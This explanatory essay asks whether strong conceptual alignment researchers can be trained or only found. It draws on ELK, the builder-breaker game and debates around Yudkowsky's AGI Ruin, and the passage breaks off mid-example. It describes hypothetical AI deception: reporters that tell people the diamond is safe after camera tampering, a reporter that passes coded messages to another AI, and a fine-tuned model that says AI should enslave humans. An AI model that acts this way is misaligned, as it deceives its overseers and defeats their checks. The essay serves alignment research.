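# Whether strong conceptual alignment researchers can be trained or only found

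## What is conceptual alignment research, and what do "trained" and "found" mean?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. The problem arises because developers train a large neural network, largely by rewarding the outputs they want, instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. They cannot tell what the finished network is aiming at just by inspecting it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest, whereas a badly trained model might manipulate and deceive.

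Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Conceptual alignment researchers work mainly by argument, definition, mathematics and threat modelling, which means working out in detail how a system could cause harm. They often reason about systems that don't exist yet. Conceptual researchers are scarce, as the London company Conjecture complained in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), and people in the field disagree about why. Some think that mentors and programs can produce them. Others think the ability is so rare, or so slow to form, that an organisation can only look for people who already have it.

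### A problem and an experiment

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a good example of a conceptual problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine a vault with a diamond in it and an AI that operates the vault's defences. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can judge whether the predicted footage looks good. The AI then searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

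To predict the footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its network. The problem is to get that information out as true answers to plain questions, such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious approach is to train a second output, a "reporter", on simple situations where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in complicated ones.

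Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's understanding of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage. On the training questions the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a plan that fools people, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

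The rest of their argument alternates between proposals and objections, as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool a second person, and to take the correct answers from the operator, who knows what really happened. A reporter that copied the onlooker's mistakes would then score worse. The objection is that a better simulator, one that considers every trick a human could have thought of, would also pass this training but still fail on a plan beyond human understanding. Their goal is a training strategy for which they can think of no counterexample, even after trying hard. The game has roughly the role in their work that proof has in theoretical fields and experiment has in empirical ones.

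For comparison, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including some to the effect that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. To test whether the insecure code itself was the cause, they trained one control model on secure code and another on the same insecure code with requests that openly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. Neither showed similar behaviour, so they suspected that the apparent intent behind the examples makes the difference. Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

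In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classes ELK as conceptual and the insecure-code work as empirical. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside his category because physicists could check it by prediction and mathematics. He groups proofs with ordinary science for the same reason. The common usage is looser and counts mathematics about agents, goals and honesty as conceptual alignment research. Neither definition requires an unusual kind of mind. The work differs from other research in how hard it is to tell whether one has done it well.

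That can change with time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises ELK mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI reads weather reports and must answer a question about sunshine, which no instrument recorded. The developers cannot reward the true answer directly because they do not know it. The paper proves that no training strategy that uses feedback on behaviour alone is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. (Such training might still produce one by luck, and the theorem does not cover methods that look inside the network.) Christiano and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either make real progress towards a solution or see clearly why the problem is hard. The theorem is a good candidate for explaining why it is hard, but it came four and a half years after they posed the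 problem, and other people proved it.

### Weak feedback

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, learning whether it worked and adjusting. Betley and colleagues had a short loop, in which they trained a model, counted the bad answers and built the next control. Researchers can get a short loop even on a problem that resembles ELK. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and to deny having it. Because they had planted the secret, they could score every method of extracting it. Researchers can't score methods this way on the original ELK problem, because the case that matters is the one where no human knows the answer.

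Carlsmith writes that what remains is to think about the work and argue over it. He judges the human record in fields that rely on this, such as philosophy and futurism, to be fairly weak, with widespread and long-lasting disagreements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry to alignment research as a whole. Researchers want to know whether a deployed model will do something misaligned, but they cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out, so they study stand-ins and judge how far the results carry over. The 20% figure is solid for GPT-4o, but what it means for a far more capable system is a matter of judgment. Repeated testing has tended to weed out mistakes in this kind of judgment in physics, but it does so less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. The difference between conceptual and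 empirical work is therefore one of degree, though it is large.

One commenter on *PSA* (2026), a forum post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, defended doing research under these conditions. The commenter granted that theory without tests is very hard and has a poor historical record, but saw no better option, because the decisive experiment would mean building the system that people fear.

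Weak feedback can leave a learner's mistakes uncorrected for a long time. Conjecture found that newcomers to conceptual work have trouble getting any feedback at all. It comes mainly from other researchers, and beginners usually do not know any. Organised feedback can also be limited. After offering prizes for ELK proposals, the Alignment Research Center warned entrants in *ELK prize results* that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that not winning a prize was no consistent signal of a proposal's value. Weak feedback probably harms research taste most. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, and presumably people sharpen it by seeing which of their hunches turn out well. If that takes four years per hunch, a researcher gets few such lessons in a career.

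The same weakness affects anyone who has to judge a researcher. A mentor or hiring committee cannot look up whether a candidate's argument was correct, and Carlsmith notes that people in the field disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He adds that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers. If that is also true in alignment, experts can still recognise skill to some extent. Otherwise, the dispute about training becomes very hard to settle, because nobody could say which researchers turned out well.

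### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that strong conceptual researchers "can't be trained" may mean any of four things:

- Rarity: the ability is a stable trait, and few people have it.
- Slowness: people can learn it, but only over years.
- Apprenticeship: it passes only through close work with someone who already has it.
- Opacity: nobody can recognise in advance who has it or will develop it.

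Slowness, opacity and rarity are easy to confuse because they lead to similar experiences. Suppose half of all good mathematics graduates would become strong conceptual researchers after six years of serious work, but none would show much promise before the fourth year, and no interview or test could identify the right half. Slowness and opacity would then be true, and rarity would be false. Yet a three-month course would produce almost none of these researchers. The only strong researchers would be the few who were able to continue for six years with little to show for it, and everyone would take them for rare talents.

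Apprenticeship can create the same illusion. If people can learn the skill only from someone who has it, and few people do, strong researchers will be scarce however many others could have learned it. Conjecture adds that close mentorship also passes on the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is, which makes it harder for the student to pursue a very different approach.

The case for finding researchers therefore needs rarity to be true and opacity to be at least partly false, because an organisation can't search for an ability it has no way to recognise. If the ability is rare but shows up in an afternoon's test, an organisation can go out and find people who have it. If it is rare and opaque, the organisation can only give many people a chance and wait. The case for training researchers needs rarity to be false, and the length and form of the training then depend on slowness and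 apprenticeship.

### Training effect and selection effect

We would expect a program's alumni to do well if it taught them well or if it admitted strong people, so their success alone doesn't show whether they were trained or found.

Suppose that 500 people apply to a program and the staff admit 50. Three years later, 20 of those 50 (40%) are strong conceptual researchers, compared with 18 of the 450 rejected applicants (4%). The alumni are ten times as likely to succeed, but this could be true even if the program taught them nothing, because the staff might have selected 20 people who would have become strong researchers anyway.

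The training effect is the difference a program makes to a person's later ability, compared with the same person without it. The selection effect is the part of a program's good results that comes from admitting people who would have done well anyway. Between them they make up the gap between the people whom the staff admitted and the people whom they turned down:

gap (36 points) = training effect (0) + selection effect (36)

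If instead only 15 of the 50 would have succeeded without the program, or 30%, the same gap divides differently:

gap (36 points) = training effect (10) + selection effect (26)

The visible figures, 40% and 4%, are the same in both cases. They can also rank programs in the wrong order. A program that took 50 unpromising people and produced three strong researchers, none of whom would have become one without it, has a training effect of 6 points. That is a larger effect than the famous program has with ineffective teachers, although the results look much worse.

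We still need to know how the people who got in would have done without the program. Nobody can observe that for any one person, but a comparison group can provide an estimate. The cleanest method is for staff to choose applicants they consider equally good, assign the places by lottery, and follow the losers as closely as the winners. Failing that, they can compare the last people they let in with the first people they turned away. Comparing alumni with people who declined a place is weaker, since many of those who declined will have had a better offer. Testing participants before and after the program is not enough by itself, because they might have improved over those months anyway.

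Weak feedback also makes ability hard to measure. Job offers are a poor measure, since a program can supply contacts and a line on a CV without making anyone better at research. Mentors are poor judges of their own students because they may rate them highly for sharing their assumptions. Experienced researchers who do not know who attended the program would be better judges, provided they broadly agree with one another and are willing to wait some years before judging.

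The other obstacle is small sample size. By the usual statistical standards, reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 30% one takes about 350 people in each group. The first cohort of Refine, the incubator that Conjecture set up for conceptual researchers, had five members. Results from programs of that size can show that something is possible, or that it went badly once, but they cannot distinguish a moderate training effect from luck.

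Even so, some patterns would favor one of the four claims over another. If the skill is slow to form, a lottery should show no difference after three months and a growing one after several years of continued work. If it passes only by apprenticeship, people who work closely with a strong researcher should pull ahead of equally able people who get the same readings and stipend but no such mentor. Opacity is a claim about admissions, and staff could test it by recording their ratings of all applicants, including those they reject, and comparing them years later with how the applicants did. Among only those admitted, the ratings may predict nothing simply because they were all high.

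## Why do some researchers say the ability is rare and cannot be taught?

Two alignment theorists have argued in detail, for different reasons, that courses and mentoring will not produce the researchers the field needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied alignment long before it became an established field. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points, he explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, to kill everyone. In points 38 to 41, he argues that almost everyone working on the problem lacks an ability that he has and does not know how to pass on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth attributes the shortage mostly to a lack of technical background, which people can acquire, but only over years.

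### An ability that Yudkowsky cannot transmit

Yudkowsky thinks most people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because that brings them papers and funding. He thinks few would give this up for a harder problem on which they would probably fail. He also says the field has no "recognition function", meaning a way to tell real progress from the appearance of progress. He expects that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

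He says he worked out the dangers on his list without anyone prompting him, and he has little hope for people who saw them only after someone else persuaded them. Some of his analysis is bound to be wrong, he writes, and finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list did. Someone who needed persuading about the known difficulties will presumably miss the ones nobody has described yet. To him the ability is "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery", and he does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it has to do with "security mindset", roughly the habit of asking how a system will fail, and with being able to work in a chaotic field.

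Yudkowsky expects little from paying people with brilliant records in other fields $5 million each to work on alignment, which a funder might try if nobody can teach the ability. They earned those records in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad, so they may do worse in alignment, where it is hard. They also chose fields in which their talent would be easy to see, which may not be where humanity most needed it. And because the ability is rare, any particular genius probably lacks it. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties, have better odds than a random person.

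He is slightly more hopeful about promising large payments, made after the fact, to anyone who produces good work. Funders then wouldn't have to predict who will succeed. But someone would still have to decide which work was good, and he has just said that the field can't do this. The Alignment Research Center had the same trouble judging entries for its ELK prizes.

In point 41, Yudkowsky writes that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch. He had been too busy to write it for about five years, and nobody else did in that time. He says he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and failed. He concludes that humanity has only one person who can do this work.

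He is claiming both that the ability is rare and that it is hard to recognise, since he thinks funders could not identify it without his help. If he did try to replace himself, as he says, his failure is also evidence against apprenticeship, because the one person who supposedly had the skill tried to pass it on and could not. But he does not say how many people he tried to train, for how long, or by what method. He also judged the results himself, and he could easily have counted a student who became a strong researcher but disagreed with him about what matters as a failure.

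Saying "I do not know how to train it" also leaves open the possibility that someone else can. Some of what Yudkowsky writes elsewhere in the list suggests that the ability is scarce more because of circumstances than birth. He complains that scientific education leaves people unprepared for pre-paradigmatic problems, which have no agreed methods or standards of success. He also sketches a civilisation that survives AI, where half of the would-be string theorists went into alignment instead and made real progress. Normal geniuses there point out lethal dangers as a matter of course. If normal geniuses can do this in a better-organised world, many people in ours may have the potential and never develop it. But he meant the sketch as a reproach, so it shouldn't be treated as his theory of talent.

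Yudkowsky's description of how scientists usually mature supports the same view. A young scientist confidently takes on a hard problem, ignores warnings from older colleagues, and then sees their theory fail. After enough of these failures, they become a cynical veteran. Yudkowsky fears that in alignment the first big failure will kill everybody, so the field will never get its veterans, and he urges people to become cynical in advance. On this account, though, scientists in other fields do learn the attitude he wants, by failing. Alignment researchers can have some of these failures on paper. When Christiano and colleagues propose a way of training an honest AI and then find a counterexample, their theory fails without killing anyone.

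### Whether silence is evidence of inability

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, answered point 41 within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says nobody else wrote the list because nobody else had much reason to. He regards it as rhetoric or teaching material that collects points people had already made. He thinks its emphasis mostly reflects Yudkowsky's own interests, and that other people had made more careful arguments elsewhere.

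He gives the ELK report as an example, saying it contains at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half of the ten overlap with those in *AGI Ruin*. He considers the rest more important because they arise for strategies that developers might realistically use. In one, developers penalise an AI for answering slowly, hoping to favour honest answers. But if the AI works by searching internally for a procedure that does the task, most of its time may go on the search, and it may find a slow procedure sooner than a fast one. The penalty then favours the slow procedures that the developers hoped to rule out. In another, an AI's harmful actions have no visible consequences for many years, and by then the world may have become too complicated for anyone to judge them.

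Christiano is assessing his own report, so it is fair to give his judgment somewhat less weight. He and his co-authors could also draw on Yudkowsky's two decades of work on the problem. Still, their report came out in 2021, and anyone can compare it with Yudkowsky's list. If even three or four of the difficulties that appear only in the report are as serious as Christiano says, then people other than Yudkowsky had found lethal problems missing from his list, which is close to the ability he says only he has.

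The silence is only weak evidence that nobody else could have written such a list. Suppose ten other people could have, and each had an independent one in ten chance of doing so within five years. The chance that none of them did is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If there were no such people, silence would be certain. Five years of silence should therefore raise the odds that there was nobody else, rather than ten others, by a factor of about three, which is a modest shift. With fifty capable people, the chance that all of them stayed silent falls to about half a percent. On these assumptions, the silence is good evidence that there were not fifty such people, but poor evidence that there were not ten.

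One in ten may be too low. Yudkowsky is the only person everyone in this dispute agrees could have written the list, and he did not write it for about five years. He says he had failed several times to produce a well-organised version. Other people may well have assumed that if anyone wrote it, he would. He allows for one innocent explanation, that others understood the problem but could not write comprehensibly, but he does not think it likely.

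In the comments under Christiano's reply, a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment said they had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, which turned out to overlap heavily with Christiano's. The student had not published it because turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, readers might have dismissed them as the ramblings of a self-important newcomer, and someone better known would probably do it better. The same reasons would presumably keep such a student from publishing a list of dangers. Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky's habit of telling people their ideas were worthless made them stop offering any.

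The student also thought it absurd to expect a researcher to have discovered the problem alone, since nobody expects a climate scientist to have worked out independently that the climate is changing. The comparison is only partly apt, because climate science has established methods that newcomers can usefully apply, while much of the work in a pre-paradigmatic field is noticing what the problem is. Yet someone can be slow to notice the first problem and quick to notice the next, much as a chess player may need a teacher to explain pins and forks before spotting them unaided. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people who needed an argument to see the first problem will keep needing one for later problems.

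In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of his list but does not think anyone can be so confident that there are no other valuable people, although he is sure there are too few. Christiano also thinks relatively few researchers are working effectively on the problems that matter most, partly because people drift towards whatever is easiest to make progress on. That explanation is about which problems people choose, so it would hold even if many of them had the ability.

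Christiano also points out that a mathematician can develop excellent intuitions about whether a theorem is true entirely by writing and checking proofs. He suggests that Yudkowsky could back up his own intuitions similarly, by predicting what a longer and more careful argument would conclude. A learner could practice the same way without experiments, by guessing an argument's conclusion and then working through the argument to check the guess. This works only where people agree on how the argument came out, and alignment has few such arguments compared with mathematics.

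### Wentworth's two models

Wentworth calls his essay a postmortem in its title because he had given up hope that alignment would settle on good problems and methods. He draws on an old joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting" in this way, working on what is easy and neglecting what might decide whether humanity survives. He assumes this without trying to prove it and offers two explanations.

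The first explanation is about who stays in the field. Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates from a middling university, Alice and Bob, who enter a mentorship program such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his few months on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that he has produced something, but it is hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

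If funders renew people on easy problems more often than people on hard ones, a few rounds of funding can leave almost no one on the hard problems, even when the two groups are equally talented. Suppose that 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 equally able ones start on easy problems. At each round, funders renew 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones. After two rounds, one person is still working on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. An observer who met the people who remained might conclude that only one of the 200 newcomers had the ability to work on hard problems. This pattern of funding also drives out people whose ability develops slowly, before that ability can show.

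In Wentworth's other model, which is psychological, Carol also takes up ELK and realises that if an AI can tamper with the sensors, she can't trust feedback from them. She wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. He says she is now thinking about the real problem for the first time, but she sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that near-term AI will do the hard part. Most often she does not think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth thinks it is futile to argue her out of one justification, because she will find another.

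One commenter under the essay doubted that this happens, arguing that people in the field reward anyone who points out a new difficulty. Another replied that it certainly does, and that a few years earlier researchers would openly say that the real problems were too hard and that they had to make a living. A third, who tries to teach people how to think, deliberately brings students to the blank wall. They usually go quiet, which the teacher takes as the start of the real mental work. If so, the wall is a normal stage of learning, and progress depends on whether someone helps the learner stay there for more than a few seconds.

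Wentworth concludes that people stop avoiding the hard problems once they can see a way to start on them, and that some people see one right away. He names physicists in particular, and the kind of people who came to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He thinks a person needs roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", a researcher in the first years after a doctorate. He does not consider the degree itself important (he has only an undergraduate one), but he thinks doctorates in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, do not give the same general skill. He therefore advises the field to recruit such people instead of ordinary science undergraduates, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

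He has tried training people "to some extent", and came to think that there "just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". In the discussion that followed, he explained that he had picked physics postdocs mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, although he also considers raw intelligence necessary. He said people usually start to make progress by noticing that part of the problem resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools that work there.

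Wentworth's claim differs from Yudkowsky's, though both advise against relying on training programs. Yudkowsky cannot say what the ability consists of, so he has no method for teaching it, however long the course. Wentworth identifies it mostly with things that universities already teach. He thinks people could in principle learn most of it on their own, and that those who try and fail do so mainly because they lose motivation. Of the four claims, his is that the ability takes a long time to acquire. A physics postdoc has typically studied for nine or ten years, and a three-month course adds about 2.5% to that.

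### Whether he is right about the field

Wentworth blames the shortage of skill on recruitment. He believes that most newcomers arrive through university clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science undergraduates. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher who criticised the essay in a comment and a later review, replied that this is wrong for MATS, the program in the story of Alice and Bob. A commenter with inside knowledge of the program said that only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. The commenter also said that student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000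 Hours.

The figures weaken one part of the explanation. If newcomers are older and more experienced than Wentworth thought, and still choose easy problems, then lack of skill explains less of the behaviour and incentives explain more. Better recruits would face the same incentives, and he seems to recognise this when he recommends a separate community. The figures do not show that people who enter MATS have the skills of a physics postdoc, however, since a working programmer may know no more mathematics than a student, and some entrants may have first heard of alignment in a student club years earlier.

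Kwa's larger objection is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should take into account how much progress they can make. He thinks the opposite mistake, persisting for years with an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach, has probably done as much harm. Many of the leading research programs of 2018 have seen little progress since. He also points out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and that Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky lists 27 disagreements. If theorists cannot agree on the core problem, those in one camp will tend to see those in the others as flinching from it.

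This is a problem for the claim about physicists. Wentworth's evidence is that people at ILIAD saw ways to attack the problems and that many of them were making progress. Bob also had results and felt he was making progress. The difference is that Wentworth thinks the physicists' problems matter and Bob's don't. He may be right, but someone who disagrees with him about the problems will judge the same people differently. People at ILIAD were divided over the essay, and one organiser thought its blanket dismissal of mainstream work was silly.

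One commenter raised a similar doubt about the verdict on Alice, arguing that Wentworth was far too sure that ELK had defeated her and that debate was a dead end. The commenter wrote that researchers often stop at the first apparent obstacle, and that only a proof that a whole class of solutions must fail would justify giving up on that class. Friedl and colleagues later proved this for one class of training methods, so Alice was right that ELK is very hard, but nobody had that proof when researchers like her were deciding whether to give up.

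Leo Gao, another commenter, disputed that a field full of poor work is unusual. He argued that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed about the proportion but said that alignment has a worse problem because its bad work is also the most popular. Gao answered that this had been true of AI research in general. For a long time researchers looked down on simply making models larger. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and an early paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed. That line of work still led to today's systems.

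If Gao is right, the state of the field is weak evidence about how rare the ability is, because a field can produce mostly bad work and still contain enough good researchers. The comparison is too favorable to alignment in one respect, though. Researchers who bet on scale could show that their models performed better, which eventually settled the argument, whereas a conceptual researcher with the right idea may have nothing comparable to show. In the same exchange, Wentworth, who thinks well of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), conceded that with about ten times as much time it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. Many junior researchers work on interpretability, so some of the ordinary recruits he had dismissed are presumably doing work he values.

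### Learning or filtering

Wentworth's case for years of study depends on whether those years train people or only select them. One commenter asked him whether people take a doctorate to learn the relevant skills or whether the doctorate filters for people who already have them. A physics postdoc has got through university admission, a hard degree, a doctorate and a competition for jobs, and at each stage the less able or less determined tended to leave. A postdoc who sees footholds in ELK may do so because of the mathematics they learned or because of the ability and determination that got them through these stages.

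Wentworth answered that broad knowledge matters most. His own case fits, since he studied widely without a doctorate, but it is a single case, and a person who teaches himself that much is already unusual. His answer surprised one reader, who had expected him to stress skills that are hard to put into words. The commenter who had asked the question thought broad knowledge was the easiest thing to acquire and solving new problems was much harder. The commenter wrote that textbook problems have a "meant-to-be-solved" flavour, and that someone can be very good at them and still struggle with new ones. Wentworth advised picking interesting unsolved problems, preferably outside AI, and working on them for a while, but he did not say how long it takes to learn to solve new problems.

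A doctoral student in field theory, a branch of physics, also wrote in. The student believed that AI would probably kill everyone and wanted to help, but had no concrete ideas for alignment research. The student asked for an apprenticeship, expecting to start having ideas after working on the problem with somebody for a while. Wentworth holds that a physicist who understands the hard parts should see ways to start almost immediately, and this student did not, though this is one person who had not yet tried.

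Another commenter rejected the physics standard altogether. This commenter argued that the hard parts of alignment call for careful reasoning, creativity and independence rather than the sort of intelligence that physics selects for. Above all, they call for a willingness to stay confused for years with nothing to publish. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to special relativity, and nearly gave up several times. None of these qualities is extraordinary alone, but few people have them all. If one person in five had each of five such qualities, and the qualities were unrelated, one in 3,125 would have all five. The qualities probably go together to some degree, so the combination would be less rare than this.

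If the ability consists partly of patience with confusion, it would also be partly teachable, because that patience depends on having an income as well as on character. One person described working on the hard problems several times while isolated and unfunded, and burning out each time. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that the argument rests on famous successes. Many other people may have been just as obsessed and spent ten years on an idea that was wrong. Without some count of them, nobody can say how much these qualities raise a person's chances of success, or whether they are worth cultivating.

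## How is conceptual research skill taught, and which parts of it can be practised?

People who describe how they do conceptual research usually describe several skills, whereas Yudkowsky treats the ability as one thing that a person has or lacks. The skills include knowing enough to notice that a strange problem resembles a familiar one, coming up with ideas, finding the flaws in them, choosing problems that are worth the effort, and keeping going when nothing works. Someone can be good at some of these and poor at others. Learners also discover their mistakes much sooner in some than in others. A student can find out the same evening that a proof is wrong, but may need years to find out that the problem was a bad choice.

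Few researchers seem to have trained these skills on purpose. A coach who works with alignment researchers asked between 12 and 20 of them, at various organisations, how they were getting better at research. More than half had no answer, thought that such abstract work does not improve with direct practice, or said the best way to improve is just to do the work. These conversations were informal, but if the answers are typical, the lack of a known training method is weak evidence that none exists, because hardly anyone has looked for one.

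### Knowing things and having ideas

Coming up with ideas looks like the least teachable part of conceptual research. In *How to do conceptual research*, Nguyen (2024) asked Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and bargaining between AI systems, how he had arrived at three of his ideas.

One of Oesterheld's projects began with the question of how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Oesterheld knew of a theory that models a reasoner as a kind of prediction market, so he read what economists had written about prediction markets. He found a paper on getting predictions and recommendations from experts. He couldn't use its method, which relied on randomisation, but he and Vincent Conitzer adapted its formal setting to develop a mechanism called decision auctions. This is close to what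 Wentworth means by borrowing tools, and it seems quite teachable, since a student can learn to turn a vague question into a search for the nearest solved problem.

Another idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, came to him within hours, or perhaps a day, of a phone call about agents that cannot affect one another but whose choices are correlated because they reason alike. He thought that a big enough universe contains many such agents with different values, so someone who promotes the others' values as well as their own has reason to expect that the others are doing the same. He had not studied the subject in depth, and the idea struck him as obvious, though writing it up took another two years. He suspects that he just happened to have the right things in mind at the same time, such as very large universes, AI systems with arbitrary goals, and the habit, from theoretical computer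 science, of reducing one problem to another. A teacher can give students all of these but can't make students connect them.

Surrogate goals took longer to find. Oesterheld had spent about six months of full-time work, spread over two years, on a bargaining problem between two factions with powerful AI. He kept returning to the same argument: someone could give an AI values that make it a tougher bargainer, but that is just another form of aggression. While discussing it again with a colleague, Tobias Baumann, he asked whether the change could be harmless to the other side. One way is to make the AI care about something trivial as much as it cares about what its owners value. Threatening the trivial thing then works equally well, and carrying out the threat does little damage. He said that going back over an argument usually leads nowhere, but that he would have missed this idea if he had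 refused to do it.

Nguyen chose Oesterheld because Oesterheld's ideas had turned out to matter, so we can't learn from the interview how many people spent six months on bargaining and found nothing. Oesterheld was also an unusual student who, at 15, tried to work out the most useful thing he could do with his life and settled on building superhuman AI for the good of society. Still, he had read widely before each of these ideas, and he got one of them only after months of what seemed like repetition. Other people can also read widely and spend months on a problem, though they may not get the same results.

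### Finding flaws: the builder-breaker game

Finding flaws is the part of conceptual research with the best-developed methods of practice. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes alternating between inventing an alignment method and inventing a plausible story in which it fails. The builder-breaker game, which Christiano and colleagues use for ELK, gives these jobs to two players. The builder proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the proposal might go wrong, specifying only the relevant details, such as how the AI represents what is happening in the vault it guards. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that would score just as well in training. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world is impossible, or that training would produce the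 honest reporter after all. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

To win a round, the breaker has to present a clear case, not a borderline one, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly false answer, and knows the answer is false. Suppose an AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the AI is about to install a convincing fake. If it then reports that the real diamond is still there, the case meets all three conditions.

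Training a reporter on easy questions fails because it can score well by simulating what a human would believe. The builder therefore takes the correct answers from a trusted operator who tries to fool an onlooker. For example, if the cameras have a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploit number 9. The onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the onlooker's conclusion loses points because the operator knows it is false.

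The breaker replies with a simulator that checks all hundred and gets a perfect score, but still labels the diamond safe when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder responds by proposing to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could do the research and explain it to the operator, who could then exploit the new weakness too and label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. The breaker objects that the vault's AI got its knowledge through gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and that explaining this knowledge to people might take far more computing power than acquiring it did. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why. This is a problem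 because the builder's goal is a method that needs only slightly more computing power than training the AI without it. Within that limit, the assistants will leave some things unexplained, and a reporter that reasons with the best human understanding they could provide will miss any tampering that relies on those things.

The builder then replaces ordinary research with a computer search for whatever change to people's picture of the world would most improve their predictions, which Christiano calls imitative generalization. The breaker answers that the picture that predicts best may not include diamonds. A particle-by-particle description of the vault could predict the footage very well without mentioning diamonds or robbers, and an operator who had adopted it could not say whether the diamond was there.

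The remaining problem is to match the concepts people care about to whatever concepts the AI uses. Christiano and colleagues suspected that people would recognise the right match if they saw it, but could not say how. A student could simply read that conclusion, but one who has lost the earlier rounds also knows why trusted operators and clever assistants don't remove the problem.

Many people turned out to be able to take part in this exchange of proposals and counterexamples. When the Alignment Research Center offered its prizes in early 2022, it received 197 proposals in about two months and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, since true answers ought to be useful. The Center's counterexample was a reporter that passes information to the other AI in code, through its choice of words.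 Some entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The Center then imagined a reporter that hides its code in answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It gave prizes to proposals that got that far.

Most entrants explored approaches that the Center had already considered, which was more overlap than it had expected. This counts against the idea that only a handful of people can come up with such approaches, although the winners included established figures such as Holden Karnofsky and Victoria Krakovna. The overlap is less encouraging about originality, because many capable people working separately mostly arrived at the same ideas.

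### How much a player can learn from the game

Players can often find out quickly that they are wrong. In one of Christiano's failure stories, an AI simulates the world atom by atom, including the computer it runs on. When he filled in the details, he saw that this was impossible, because no computer can run a complete simulation of itself. He threw the story out and then found, still without any experiment, that it worked if the AI's model of the world was merely alien to humans and simpler than their own.

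In small enough cases, a theorist can calculate. Let d mean that the diamond is in place, and let each of two cameras show a diamond if it is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

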